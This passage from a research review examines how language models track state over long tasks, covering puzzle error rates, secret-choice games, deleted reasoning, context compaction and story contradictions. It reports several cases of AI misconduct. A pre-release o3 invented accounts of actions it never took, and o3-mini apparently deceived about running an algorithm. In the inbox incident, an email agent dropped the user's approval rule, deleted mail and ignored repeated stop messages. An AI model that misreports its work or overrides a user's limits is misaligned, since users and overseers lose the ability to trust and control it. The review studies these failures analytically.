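For GPT-4o, the estimates were $e_0 = 0.020$ (95% confidence interval 0.017 to 0.023) and $g/L = 0.001$ (0.00085 to 0.00115). The error rate therefore rises from about 2% at the start to 4.2% at step 22 and 6.4% at step 44.

| Steps | $m e_0$ | $g\,m(m+1)/(2L)$ | Bound | Bound if the rate stayed at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.44 | 0.253 | 50% | 64% |
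| 44 | 0.88 | 0.990 | 15% | 41% |

A constant error rate that gave 50% at 22 steps would give 25% at 44, so the rise in the rate lowers the figure by another ten points. GPT-4o solved 13.9% of puzzles with depths from 41 to 50. The close match is weaker evidence for the formula than it looks, because Guo and colleagues chose the two constants to fit these same results. The bound also concerns chains with no state errors, whereas the data record whether the swaps reach the target. The formula is therefore best treated as a good description of the curve. Guo and colleagues also tried a version with a third constant, which fitted slightly better.

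The paper calls the depth at which a model solves half of the puzzles its Deterministic Horizon. Across twelve models, it ranged from 19 for Qwen-2.5-7B to 31 for o3-mini. A model with a deeper horizon doesn't always solve more of the deep puzzles. Llama-3.3-70B has a horizon of 28 and GPT-4o has one of 22, but Llama solved 24.6% of the puzzles deeper than 20, while GPT-4o solved 28.3%.

Errors also clustered. The error rate was 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. Self-conditioning would produce this pattern, but so would hard puzzles or hard stretches of a puzzle, and nobody manipulated the history to tell these explanations apart.

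### What went wrong in the failed chains

Guo and colleagues sorted 2,847 failed chains, taken from PermutationProbe and seven other kinds of task, into five categories.

| Category | What the model does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| State transposition | writes an item in the wrong position | 35% |
| Operator misapplication | intends the right operation but carries it out wrongly | 27% |
| Premature termination | declares success before reaching the target | 21% |
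| Circular reasoning | returns to states it has already visited | 11% |
| Complete hallucination | writes a state that can't exist in the task | 6% |

The top two categories are hard to tell apart. The faulty swap in the example above counts as a transposition, but it could also be classed as a right operation with a wrong result. The two categories together make up 62% of the sample, so most of these failures involved an incorrect update. Circular reasoning is closer to a failure of planning. It rose from 5% of failures at depths up to 10 to 14% beyond depth 40, while transposition fell from 42% to 31%. The sample gives every range of depths equal weight, so its percentages are not the shares among all failures.

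On puzzles deeper than 20, the models solved 76% to 94% when they could call a program that finds the shortest solution, compared with 17% to 42% unaided. This is a good reason to hand such puzzles to a program. It is weaker evidence about why the models fail without one, because the program does both the planning and the state tracking, while the model only passes on the puzzle and reports the answer. Testing the models with a tool that only returned the new order after each swap would show how much of the gap comes from wrong states.

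### Is the limit built into the architecture?

Guo and colleagues argue that the horizon reflects a limit of the architecture. They attribute it to attention dilution, which they believe training can't fix. Their main evidence comes from training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 ideal solutions. Accuracy rose by 6.2 percentage points on puzzles of depth 10 or less but by only 0.9 points on those deeper than 20.

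A ceiling of about 30 steps is hard to reconcile with sums of 2,176 numbers, so it matters how the two tests differ.

| | Running sum in one answer | PermutationProbe |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | adds values it can look up | finds the swaps and tracks the order |
| State | one number | the order of 8 to 16 items |
| Strongest results | GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet | o3-mini, o3, DeepSeek-R1 |
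| Token limit | 32,000 for reasoning models | 8,192 visible tokens |
| Success rate at the stated length | 80% | 50% |
| Longest length | 2,176 | 31 |

The thresholds make the gap look smaller than it is. At 80% success, the bound for GPT-4o allows only about 9 steps. The choice of models explains only part of the gap. DeepSeek-R1, which was tested in both studies, could sum more than 100 words at 80% accuracy, but its horizon on the puzzles was 29.

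Token limits probably explain few of the failures. The hidden reasoning of models such as o3 didn't count towards the 8,192-token limit, and in a sample of 2,880 failed chains, only 12 had hit the limit or timed out. However, o3 and o3-mini ran at medium reasoning effort, so Guo and colleagues describe the reasoning models' horizons as lower bounds.

The task is therefore the most likely cause of most of the difference. For the error formula to fit GPT-5's sums, even with a base rate of zero, the rise per step would have to be more than 10,000 times smaller than the 0.001 found for GPT-4o's puzzles. If the rise came only from attention having to cover more steps, it shouldn't depend so heavily on what the steps are. The comparison is imperfect, because GPT-5 is a different model and a sum doesn't have to go through one long chain of totals. But Rahmani's code world model followed such a chain,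 and it was still 90% accurate after 128 steps when given the correct commands. Its states were smaller than those in PermutationProbe and it didn't have to plan, but it is hard to see why an architectural limit on state tracking wouldn't affect it too.

The attention measurements don't strongly support a ceiling either. Guo and colleagues measured attention entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its attention over more tokens. It rose by 0.023 bits per step from a typical starting value of 4.2 bits, or about 0.55% per step. Their formula requires about 5% per step to produce the observed rise in errors, so they acknowledge that entropy accounts for only about 11% of the effect. The other 89% would have to come from models attending less to the tokens that give the current order, which the study didn't measure separately. Entropy and accuracy were correlated (between -0.68 and -0.74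 in five models), but both change as a chain gets longer, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other.

The training experiment tested one model with 8 billion parameters and one training method, imitating finished solutions. Reinforcement learning, which produced the reasoning models that summed hundreds of words, might help more. The twelve models, used in this way, became unreliable on such puzzles after 20 to 30 swaps, but this doesn't show that every transformer must.

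### Errors that carry over in long data analyses

Both studies used artificial tasks with a single state that a program could check. In a real data analysis, an analyst keeps track of many results and often changes the definitions behind them. *LongDS-Bench* contains 68 data analysis tasks with about 33 requests each, based on notebooks from Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. The user may replace a filter, try an assumption for one question only, or ask for a result as it stood before an earlier change. On average, a request refers to work from about 11 turns earlier. The best of five models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 48% of the requests correctly.

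Inherited mistakes (cascade errors), wrong versions of a result and failures to recall information together made up 52% to 69% of the failures. Kimi K2.6 had the highest share. Recall failures were the least common of the three types.

A cascade error is like model A's fourth dinner, where the model adds the price correctly to a wrong total. The step counts as correct for step accuracy but as a failure for the task. Such failures can accumulate without a rise in the error rate, because one wrong table can make every later answer that depends on it wrong.

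Accuracy fell by almost 47 percentage points between the first and the last tenth of a task. Inherited errors must account for some of this drop, but later requests also differ from early ones. Models did worse on requests that drew on more earlier results or restored an older version, and neither kind can come at the start. The models also took fewer actions per request as a task went on, which gave them fewer chances to detect an early mistake.

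The benchmark's error labels can't show whether earlier mistakes also made new ones more likely, as they did in the running-sum experiment. Sinha and colleagues looked for this effect in failed runs from three other benchmarks for agents, which are models that act through tools. They judged that roughly 20% of failures in GAIA, 33% in WebShop and 48% in ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. These figures are loose estimates, because they relied on their own reading of other researchers' notes and counted runs in which the agent misjudged its progress or blamed the wrong cause for a failure.

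*LongDS-Bench* also tested a partial remedy. At one point in each task, it cleared all the variables and tables that the model's code had created, so the model had to rebuild them from the conversation. Results improved slightly on tasks where the model had got less than 70% of the later requests right without the reset, and got much worse on tasks where it had done better than that. This makes sense if the reset removed wrong results in the first group and useful ones in the second. But part of the pattern would appear even if the reset did nothing, because an unusually bad run tends to be followed by a better one, and an unusually good run by a worse one. The earlier answers also stayed in the conversation, so a model that rebuilt its tables could still copy a wrong number from the text.

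## When the state was never written down or has been removed

In the running-sum and puzzle tests, the model's context contained everything it needed, even if the model used it badly. But a model can also refer to a state that its context doesn't contain. Suppose a user asks the model to pick a surprise dinner and keep it secret, and the model replies that it has chosen one, but no dish appears in the text. If the user then asks whether the dinner contains fish, the model has to answer about a choice it may never have made. The same problem arises if the model did name a dish in its reasoning but a program has since deleted that reasoning, or if a summary has replaced the message that named the dish.

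### Ten probabilities that should add up to one

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model that claims to have made a secret choice has really made one. The user asks the model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it, and the model confirms in a standard reply that it has one. The user then asks about only one number, for example whether it is 4. The researchers ran 200 separate conversations for each of the ten possible questions.

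If the model settled on a number $X$ before the question and answers honestly, it says yes to $i$ exactly when $X = i$. The probabilities of a yes must therefore add up to one, whichever numbers the model prefers:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes to } i) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} P(X = i) = 1.$$

The version of GPT-4o from August 2024 came close to this.

| Number asked about | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
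|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes answers out of 200 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 11 | 10 | 40 | 121 | 25 | 1 | 1 |

That makes 217 yes answers, so the sum is 217/200, or 1.085. Chance alone would move the sum by about 0.06, so 1.085 is compatible with 1. GPT-4.1 answered no in all 2,000 conversations, which gives a sum of 0. It can't have picked a number and answered truthfully, because one of the ten questions would have named that number.

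Seven of the 17 models scored exactly 0, and only three came within 0.2 of 1. The printed value for o1-mini is slightly below zero, which is impossible, so it must be a misprint. Most of the models date from 2024 and early 2025.

GPT-4o's good result looks like a coincidence. When the range was 1 to 3, its sum was 2.18, so on average it answered yes to more than two of the three numbers. For 1 to 20, the sum was 0.08. Huang and colleagues think that models ignore the supposed secret and estimate how likely a guess is to be right, so they answer no when the range is large. This explanation fits the range from 1 to 2 less well, because a guess there is right half the time but the sum was still 0.

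The individual answers also don't fit a stored number. The text before the question is the same in every conversation, so the keys and values that the model caches for it are the same too, apart from tiny numerical differences. A number stored there would be the same every time, and a model that answered truthfully would say yes to it in all 200 conversations. GPT-4o said yes to 7 in only 121 of them. A model could also get a sum of 1 without storing anything, by working out each time it is asked that it would have picked 7. A sum of 1 is therefore weak evidence for a fixed choice, although a sum far from 1 is good evidence against one.

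### A guessing game and a mind-reading trick

Huang and colleagues also played a version of Twenty Questions with up to 250 questions. The model claims to have an object in mind and compares it with others by volume, length, weight, density or hardness. It fails as soon as none of the 60 possible objects fits all its answers, for example if it answers that the object is heavier than an elephant and lighter than a cat. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, after 41 questions on average. GPT-4o completed 13.5% of its games.

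The researchers conclude that the main difficulty is keeping track of the object. But when they named the object at every step, GPT-4o still completed only 21% of games, and 27.5% when they also gave it the correct rankings. Even with 99.5% accuracy per answer, a model would have only a 29% chance of answering 250 questions without a mistake.

Their other test is a mathematical magic trick. The user asks the model to think of four numbers and then dictates a series of steps. This is how it goes with 4, 9, 2 and 7:

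| Instruction | Numbers left |
|---|---|
| Repeat the four numbers | 4 9 2 7 4 9 2 7 |
| Move the first number to the end | 9 2 7 4 9 2 7 4 |
| Insert the first three somewhere in the middle | 4 9 2 7 9 2 7 4 |
| Set the first number aside (here, 4) | 9 2 7 9 2 7 4 |
| Insert the first number somewhere in the middle | 2 9 7 9 2 7 4 |
| Remove the first three | 9 2 7 4 |
| Move the first number to the end, seven times | 4 9 2 7 |
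| Remove the second number, then move the first to the end, three times | 4 |

The last number always equals the one set aside, and the model has to name both at the end. Without written reasoning, most models named matching numbers in fewer than 6% of trials, and the best, Llama 3.1 405B, did so in 26%. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, succeeded in all 150 trials.

R1 didn't need to have stored any numbers to do this. It could have invented four when the final question came and worked through all the steps in its chain of thought. That would explain how it scored 100% here but only 0.64 on the number-guessing test. GPT-4.1 often refused the task because nobody had given it any numbers.

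### Hangman with a private note

In Hangman, the host picks a secret word and the player guesses letters. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that a model can't host this game reliably if it sees only the public conversation. Suppose the board shows "_ a t", the secret could be "cat" or "hat", and the player guesses "c". The right answer is yes for "cat" and no for "hat", but the conversation is the same in both cases, so the model is equally likely to answer yes in both and can't be reliably right in each.

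The proof assumes that the model could have picked either word. It doesn't rule out a model that always picks "planet" and works out that choice again at every turn, which would stay consistent without any memory. GPT-OSS 120B, one of the models tested, did choose "planet" more often than any other word, but not reliably enough to stay consistent in practice.

Baldelli and colleagues tested models by stopping each game after four turns and making several copies of it. In one copy, they asked the model for the secret word. In the others, they asked whether the secret word was a particular candidate. They used five candidates that all fitted the board, including the word the model revealed. A model passed if it said yes to the revealed word and no to the other four. They ran the same test with a diagnosis exercise, in which the model plays a patient with a hidden illness and a medical student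 asks about symptoms.

All four models the researchers tested write a chain of thought before each reply, which ordinary chat programs delete before the next turn. The researchers compared deleting the reasoning with keeping all of it, and with a short note that the player can't see. After every reply, a separate step updates the note, which might contain the secret word, the guessed letters and the remaining lives. The table gives the percentage of 50 games that each model passed.

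| Game and what the model keeps | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, public conversation only | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Hangman, all reasoning | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Hangman, private note | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |
| Diagnosis, public conversation only | 2 | 26 | 12 | 14 |
| Diagnosis, all reasoning | 66 | 54 | 16 | 82 |
| Diagnosis, private note | 70 | 96 | 18 | 56 |

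The note was usually shorter than 100 tokens, about a tenth as long as the full reasoning. It worked less well when the model had to decide when to update it, and Qwen3 32B passed only 12% of Hangman games instead of 92%. Four existing memory systems hardly helped with Hangman (0% to 14%), because they store what the conversation already contains, such as the player's wish to guess the letter "h".

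A private note isn't always enough. Qwen3 32B scored below 21% on the diagnosis exercise with every kind of note. Without a note, it often named the illness in the conversation, which the researchers count as a failure even if the model is consistent.

### When a late choice is an error

A model that chooses only when asked isn't necessarily doing anything wrong. If the user wants a surprise on Saturday, it doesn't matter whether the model picks salmon on Tuesday or on Saturday morning. A Hangman host without a fixed word can also appear to play correctly, as long as at least one word fits all its answers so far. Such a host would fail Baldelli and colleagues' test, because different copies of the game could settle on different words. But a real player sees only one copy, so the failure rates in the table don't show how often players would notice a contradiction.

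Choosing late becomes an error if the final choice conflicts with an earlier answer. For example, if the model has said that Saturday's dinner contains no fish, choosing salmon would contradict that answer.

It's also an error if someone relies on the choice having been made in advance. In a bet on the secret number, a host who hadn't fixed a number could always avoid losing. In the diagnosis exercise, a student could reason correctly from every answer and still lose because the model settled on another illness that fitted the symptoms equally well. Even a consistent transcript wouldn't show that the exercise was fair.

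The claim to have chosen already is a hallucinated state if the model has chosen nothing, whether or not it does any harm.

### Reasoning that disappears between turns

Sometimes the model did choose a secret word. Baldelli and colleagues tried Hangman in three commercial chat products in November 2025, including Gemini 3, which shows users a summary of its reasoning. In the first turn, the summary showed GALAXY as the secret word, and the model drew six blanks. When the user asked whether the word had an A, the new summary showed JUNGLE, and the model answered no. The earlier reasoning was apparently no longer in its context, so it picked another six-letter word.

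A similar gap could explain some false accounts of past work. In April 2025, the research group Transluce found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 invented accounts of actions it had not taken. One proposed explanation is that the model no longer had access to its earlier reasoning, so when a user asked how it got an answer, it had to produce a plausible story from the visible conversation, much as Gemini produced a second word.

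The Hangman results make this more plausible, because the same models became far more consistent when they kept their reasoning. They were also prompted to use it, which may account for some of the gain. But the games only involve keeping track of a secret word, and they don't test whether missing reasoning leads models to claim they have run a program.

It can't explain all of them. Halstead and Westover describe requests that are too hard for a model, such as carrying out an algorithm exactly as written and reporting the result. Models sometimes claim to have done this when they haven't. In an example from o3-mini, the two researchers see deliberate deception in the chain of thought that led to the answer. That reasoning was still in the context when the model made its claim, so its removal can't have caused the false account. (The wording of a chain is imperfect evidence of what the model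 computed, so "deliberate" may be too strong.)

An experimenter could separate the explanations by asking the same follow-up questions with and without the earlier reasoning. If the model invents just as many actions when it can read what it did, the deletion isn't the problem. Keeping all the reasoning fills the context quickly, and deleting it may have helped Qwen3 avoid building on its old mistakes in the running-sum test.

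### How compaction can lose an instruction

Deleting old reasoning leaves the user's messages in place, but compaction can remove those as well. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, use the following procedure for agents:

1. The program adds every action and its result to the conversation until the length passes a threshold, such as 12,000 tokens.
2. It tells the model to stop working and write a recap.
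3. It starts a new conversation with the system prompt (the developer's general instructions), the original task and the recap.
4. The model continues from there, and the program repeats the procedure when the new conversation gets too long.

Suppose a user asks a model to plan five peanut-free dinners for at most 60 dollars and order the ingredients. After the second dinner, the user adds, "Don't order anything until I've approved the plan." The program then compacts the conversation, and the model writes this recap: "Curry (12 dollars) and soup (9) chosen, total 21. Next: choose three more dinners, then order the ingredients." Every fact in the recap is correct, but it omits the approval rule. The model still sees the peanut ban because the program supplies the original task again. If the user now asks what rules apply, the model can't mention the approval rule, unlike the models that could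 restate a rule while breaking it.

Belcak and colleagues' recap prompt for coding tasks asks for the objective, established facts, changes, checks, failed approaches and the remaining plan. The printed outline has no heading for rules that a user adds along the way, although it leaves room for extra instructions. The researchers found that the best recaps select what the remaining work requires rather than summarising everything. Such a recap may omit a prohibition if the model doesn't see that it applies to a later step.

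Repeated compaction adds to the risk. If each recap has a 95% chance of keeping a rule, independently of the others, the rule has about a 60% chance of surviving ten compactions. Some losses are certain, because a recap of limited length can't hold an unlimited list of random results. Belcak and colleagues give the example of an agent that repeatedly tosses a coin and must later report the result of one particular toss. Eventually, some of the results will be lost.

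### Little loss of accuracy, on tasks that stay in view

Belcak and colleagues nevertheless found that frequent compaction did little harm to two strong models. The table compares the percentage of tasks solved with the full history and with the tightest limit they tried. That limit was 16,000 tokens for the first four benchmarks, 12,000 for BFCLv3 and 8,000 for τ²-bench.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
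|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | fixes reported software bugs | 70.0 → 68.8 | 84.4 → 84.6 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | the same in nine programming languages | 66.3 → 64.3 | 79.3 → 77.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | completes command-line tasks | 47.2 → 48.3 | 87.6 → 85.4 |
| FRAMES | combines facts from Wikipedia articles | 81.0 → 79.6 | 90.2 → 87.1 |
| BFCLv3 | uses software tools over several user requests | 62.0 → 62.5 | 39.5 → 39.5 |
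| τ²-bench | handles customer requests under set policies | 79.3 → 78.8 | 73.9 → 73.9 |

On average, Opus lost about half a percentage point and GPT-5.6 Sol lost about one. FRAMES was the only benchmark on which both models did worse at every limit, perhaps because its answers depend on facts collected along the way.

Many of these runs involved little compaction. On SWE-bench Verified, the median at the tightest limit was one compaction per task for Opus and two for GPT-5.6 Sol, though one task had 61. When a harder test compacted the conversation after every action, Opus still solved 70.2% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 84.4% to 82.4%.

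Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were less robust. All five tested did worse on SWE-bench Verified at the tightest limit, and Qwen 3 Coder Next fell from 53.0% to 3.6%. Belcak and colleagues attribute that drop mostly to the model's wordy output, which left it too little room to make progress between compactions, so the drop isn't evidence of forgotten instructions.

These benchmarks are a weak test of standing constraints. The program supplies the system prompt and the task again after each compaction, so a rule stated there can't get lost. BFCLv3 and τ²-bench come closest to testing rules that arrive later, because their users provide information over several turns. The stable scores suggest that the agents usually kept what they needed. But the scores cover whole tasks and don't show whether an agent kept a particular rule, and τ²-bench's policies are presumably among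 the instructions the program repeats. Belcak and colleagues themselves say that people who work alongside a coding agent commonly see it lose their earlier preferences.

One test would be to have the user state a rule halfway through a task, then trigger a compaction and check both the recap and the later output. If the recap omits the rule, the model has lost it. If the recap includes the rule and the model still breaks it, the model has failed to follow an instruction it had. Runs without compaction would show how often the model breaks the rule even when the original instruction is still in context.

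Belcak and colleagues propose storing the full conversation and giving the agent a tool to search it. This solves the coin-toss problem, because the agent can identify what to look up from the question. It is less useful for a forgotten prohibition, because an agent about to order the ingredients has no cue to search for a rule that is missing from its context. Copying every user instruction into each new conversation would be safer, provided the program also removes any that the user has withdrawn.

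### An agent in a researcher's inbox

An incident from February 2026 may have happened this way. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, had connected her email to OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act on a user's behalf. In a post that Simon Willison quotes on his blog, she says she asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and during the compaction, she writes, "it lost my original instruction".

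The sources disagree about the damage. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails, while Fortune (2026) quotes a professor who told a conference that the agent had deleted the entire inbox.

Yue diagnosed the cause herself and wasn't certain of it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that when another user suggested she had also told the agent to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all the instructions of that kind she could find but might have missed something. A leftover instruction to be proactive could have caused the deletions or made them more likely. The recap would help settle this, since it would show whether the request to wait had survived.

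Between 6:01 and 6:03 pm, Yue then sent three messages telling the agent to stop, but it kept running commands. Compaction also doesn't explain this, because the messages were new and an earlier summary can't have removed them. The program may have held them back until the agent finished what it was doing, or the model may have received them and carried on.

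## Contradictions in long stories

In the dinner plan, "use the rice already at home" was an error because the user had never mentioned any rice. In a story, a model can put rice in a cupboard by writing that it is there. The model invents most of a story's facts, so they can't be checked against anything outside the text. An error is usually a conflict between two passages, such as a cupboard that is empty in one scene and holds a sack of rice in the next, although nobody has bought any.

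Such a conflict may also be deliberate. Narrators can lie, twists can overturn what the reader believed, and characters can be mistaken about their own world. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), which describes a memory system for models that write fiction, gives an example in which Leo leaves a key in a drawer and Mara moves it into a hollow book while he is away. If Leo then looks for the key in the drawer, the story is consistent even though his belief is false. It would be an error for him to go straight to the book, because he doesn't know the key was moved.

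A simple program can check whether section 12 contains the word "lighthouse", but it can't make distinctions like these, so researchers use language models as judges.

### Two thousand prompts and a checker

The largest test of this kind is ConStory-Bench, introduced in *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) and built from seven public collections of stories and writing prompts. It has 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Some give only a minimal plot, while others include an opening, an outline, or a beginning and an ending.

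The benchmark sorts errors into five categories with 19 subtypes.

| Category | Subtypes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline and plot | 6 | heavy snow falls on a hot July afternoon |
| Characterisation | 4 | a woman doesn't recognise someone she knows well |
| World and setting | 3 | a wizard casts three spells where one should exhaust her |
| Facts and details | 3 | green eyes turn brown |
| Narration and style | 3 | "I" becomes "he" in the middle of a scene |

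Not all of these are conflicts between two passages. An abandoned plot element is an omission, and an iPhone in Victorian London, one of the paper's examples, conflicts with what the reader knows about history.

The checker uses OpenAI's o4-mini as its judge and works in four stages:

1. It extracts passages that might contain a contradiction, using a separate prompt for each category.
2. It pairs the passages and classifies each pair as consistent or contradictory.
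3. For each contradiction, it records the two quotations, an explanation and the type of error.
4. It writes all this, with the positions of the quotations, into a report in a fixed format.

Longer stories offer more chances for error, so the main score is a density. For a story with $e$ errors and $w$ words,

$$\text{density} = \frac{e}{w/10{,}000}.$$

An 8,000-word story with two errors has a density of 2.5 errors per 10,000 words. A model's score is the average density of its stories, which differs from its total errors divided by its total words. Li and colleagues illustrate the measure with five stories that contain six errors in 32,800 words, but they divide the totals and get 1.83. Their formula requires averaging the five densities, which gives 1.43.

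### Scores and story lengths

| System | Errors per 10,000 words | Average words | Errors per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.113 | 9,050 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 8,929 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.541 | 3,724 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 1,241 | 0.09 |
| DOME | 1.033 | 8,399 | 0.84 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 3.447 | 1,442 | 0.38 |
| LongAlign-13B | 3.664 | 1,624 | 0.20 |

DOME plans a story with an outline and keeps a memory of what it has written. GPT-5 had the lowest error density of all the systems tested, and LongAlign had the highest. Most of the errors were in facts and timelines. Claude, for example, made 0.224 factual and 0.128 timeline errors per 10,000 words, but only 0.064 in the other three categories combined.

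GPT-5 and GPT-4o made the same number of errors per story, but GPT-5's stories were seven times as long, so it had a lower error density (fewer errors per word). Error density doesn't show that GPT-4o fell short of the requested length, or how many errors it would have made in a longer story. A 1,200-word story has few facts to contradict, and none of them are far back in the text. If facts appear at a steady rate, a story seven times as long contains about fifty times as many pairs of facts that could conflict. A low error density in a short story is therefore weak evidence that a model could write a consistent long one.

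Very short stories can also distort the average, because a single error in 500 words gives a density of 20. About 90% of LongAlign's stories had fewer than 1,000 words. Dividing its total errors by its total words would give a density of about 1.2 instead of 3.664, lower than MiniMax-M1's density of about 2.6 by the same method.

To give credit for length, Li and colleagues also rank the systems on each prompt by $w/(1+e)$, where $w$ is the story's word count and $e$ is its number of errors, and average the ranks. This score has the opposite weakness, since a 9,000-word story with one error scores 4,500 and beats a flawless 4,000-word story. DOME made about five times as many errors per story as Gemini 2.5 Pro but ranks ahead of it because its stories were longer. GPT-5 comes first whether its average rank is 2.80, as in the paper's text, or 3.05, as in the table.

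Li and colleagues report that the number of errors grows roughly linearly with story length. The correlation was 0.478 for Claude and 0.973 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The 0.973 must come from averages over groups of stories of similar length, because most DeepSeek stories had no errors, so length couldn't correlate that strongly with the error counts of individual stories. A constant error rate would also produce linear growth, so this result doesn't show that models get worse as a story goes on.

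### How good is the checker?

To test the checker, the researchers had a Qwen3 model write 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors, 200 in each category. The checker found 550 of them (55%), and 88.4% of its 622 reports matched a planted error. It found 62.5% of the factual errors but only 35% of those in narration and style. This difference may make style errors look rarer than they are, but it can't explain why Claude had more than fifty times as many factual errors as style errors.

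Two professional web novelists did much worse, finding an average of about 14% of the errors according to the table (17.1% in the text). But they were paid a dollar per story and finished all 200 within two days. If the stories were about 5,400 words long, as that model's usually are, each novelist would have needed more than 30 hours a day to read them at normal speed. They must have skimmed, so the comparison is weak evidence of how many errors a careful reader would find.

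The 72 reports that matched no planted error come to 0.36 per story, almost the same as the 0.37 errors per story counted for Claude. Claude's errors needn't all be false alarms, because some of the 72 may be real mistakes that nobody planted, and GPT-5's much lower count shows that the checker doesn't average 0.36 false alarms on every model's stories. But the 88.4% comes from stories with five planted errors each, and a larger share of the reports could be wrong in a benchmark where most stories have no reported error.

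The paper's own examples give some reason to worry. Li and colleagues print five detections, one per category, as representative, and at least three have an innocent reading:

- A narrator lives beneath the ruins of an opera house and later recalls a night when it was "alive with anticipation". The checker reports a contradiction, but this could be a flashback.
- Another narrator has been hitchhiking since the age of twenty-one, "a full decade before the millennium turned", and later says he has done it for "about six years". The checker took the first statement to mean ten years of hitchhiking. It more naturally means that he started around 1990, so both statements would be true in 1996.
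- In the third, the checker reports a change from third to first person because one sentence describes a trembling cabin and another begins with "I". A first-person narrator can describe a cabin.

Five examples are too few to estimate an error rate. Dorian's eyes change from blue to emerald within eleven paragraphs, which looks like a mistake, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that the checker doesn't distinguish errors from surprise endings or information the author deliberately withholds.

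The benchmark also lacks scores for human authors, who contradict themselves too. As a rough comparison, Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025) found in *Finding Flawed Fictions* that plot holes were detected more than twice as often in stories generated by language models as in the human-written originals. False alarms can occur with both kinds of story, so the difference is more informative than either rate alone.

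Scores from different studies are rarely comparable. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash has a density of 6.2 when it writes a story of about 9,400 words directly. In another 2026 study, it has a density of 0.66 at about 12,100 words. The studies use different prompts, writing procedures and judges. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, while *MUSE* (2026) uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a sample of only 38 prompts.

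### Do contradictions cluster in the middle?

For each error, the checker records where the story establishes a fact and where it contradicts it. Li and colleagues say the contradictions mostly fall between 40% and 60% of the way through the story, but only two of their averages for seven subtypes are in that range, those for dates and seasons (48.9%) and quantities (40.6%). Four others are between 34% and 40%, and the average for confusions of perspective is 12.2%.

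An average position near the middle doesn't show that contradictions cluster there, because contradictions spread evenly over a story would average 50%. The measured averages are all lower, so the reported errors come somewhat early. The stories may have more errors near the opening, or the judge may detect errors more reliably there than in the rest.

The distance between the two passages averaged 31.0% of the story for geographical contradictions and 29.7% for dates and seasons, but only 4.7% for confusions of perspective. A model would need to keep track of places or times over much of the story to avoid the first two kinds, but would mostly need to stay consistent with the last few paragraphs to avoid the third.

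### Entropy as a warning sign

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities over the candidates for the next token:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

Entropy is 0 bits when one token is certain, 1 bit when two tokens are equally likely, and 2 bits when four are. Li and colleagues computed entropy for two Qwen3 models, using the 20 most likely tokens at each position.

| Model | Whole text | Erroneous passages | Difference |
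|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.073 bits | 1.280 bits | +19.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.144 bits | 1.281 bits | +12.0% |

They conclude that high entropy is an early warning and suggest that a program should check a passage whenever its entropy passes a threshold, but they didn't test such a threshold. The comparison with the whole text also doesn't show that the higher entropy is related to contradictions. Erroneous passages tend to contain names, numbers, dates and colours, and a model usually has several plausible options for those, whether or not it picks one that fits the story. For example, "she had" may lead to many eye colours, while "once upon a" leads almost only to "time". A better comparison would match each wrong eye colour with a correct mention of an eye colour at a similar point in another story.

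Even a real difference in entropy might not be useful for finding errors, because errors are rare. Qwen3-4B made about 1.7 errors per 10,000 words, or roughly 670 sentences of 15 words each. Suppose a threshold caught 60% of the erroneous sentences and wrongly flagged 20% of the correct ones. A program would then flag about 134 sentences to find one error. That might be acceptable if each check is quick, but a flag alone would be weak evidence that a sentence is wrong. The published figures show that entropy accompanies errors in two fairly small models, but whether it predicts them is still unknown.

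### A written record of the story's state

A checker only finds contradictions after the model has finished writing. *ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, August 2026) presents a method that tries to prevent them during writing. The method works with existing models and requires no training.

ConWriter writes one scene at a time and keeps two records. One holds what should stay fixed, such as the premise, the rules of the world and the characters' attributes. The other holds what changes: past events, the current state of people and objects, their relations, the timeline and unresolved plot threads. Before each scene, ConWriter derives three kinds of condition. For the scene in which Mara moves the key, they might look like this:

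| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Must hold before the scene | the key is in the drawer and Leo is away |
| Must hold after it | the key is in the hollow book |
| Must not happen | Leo finds out |

The model then drafts the scene, and ConWriter checks whether the draft meets these conditions and looks for more general errors. If it finds a violation, it has the model rewrite only the sentences responsible. When ConWriter accepts a scene, it updates the record of changing facts. If repeated repairs fail, it rejects the scene and leaves the record as it was, so that a mistake can't become the basis for later scenes.

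The developers tested ConWriter on 20 ConStory-Bench prompts, with minimum lengths of 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 words. The table shows how much ConWriter lowered error density compared with direct writing.

| Model | 3,000 words | 6,000 words | 12,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 79% | 82% | 51% |
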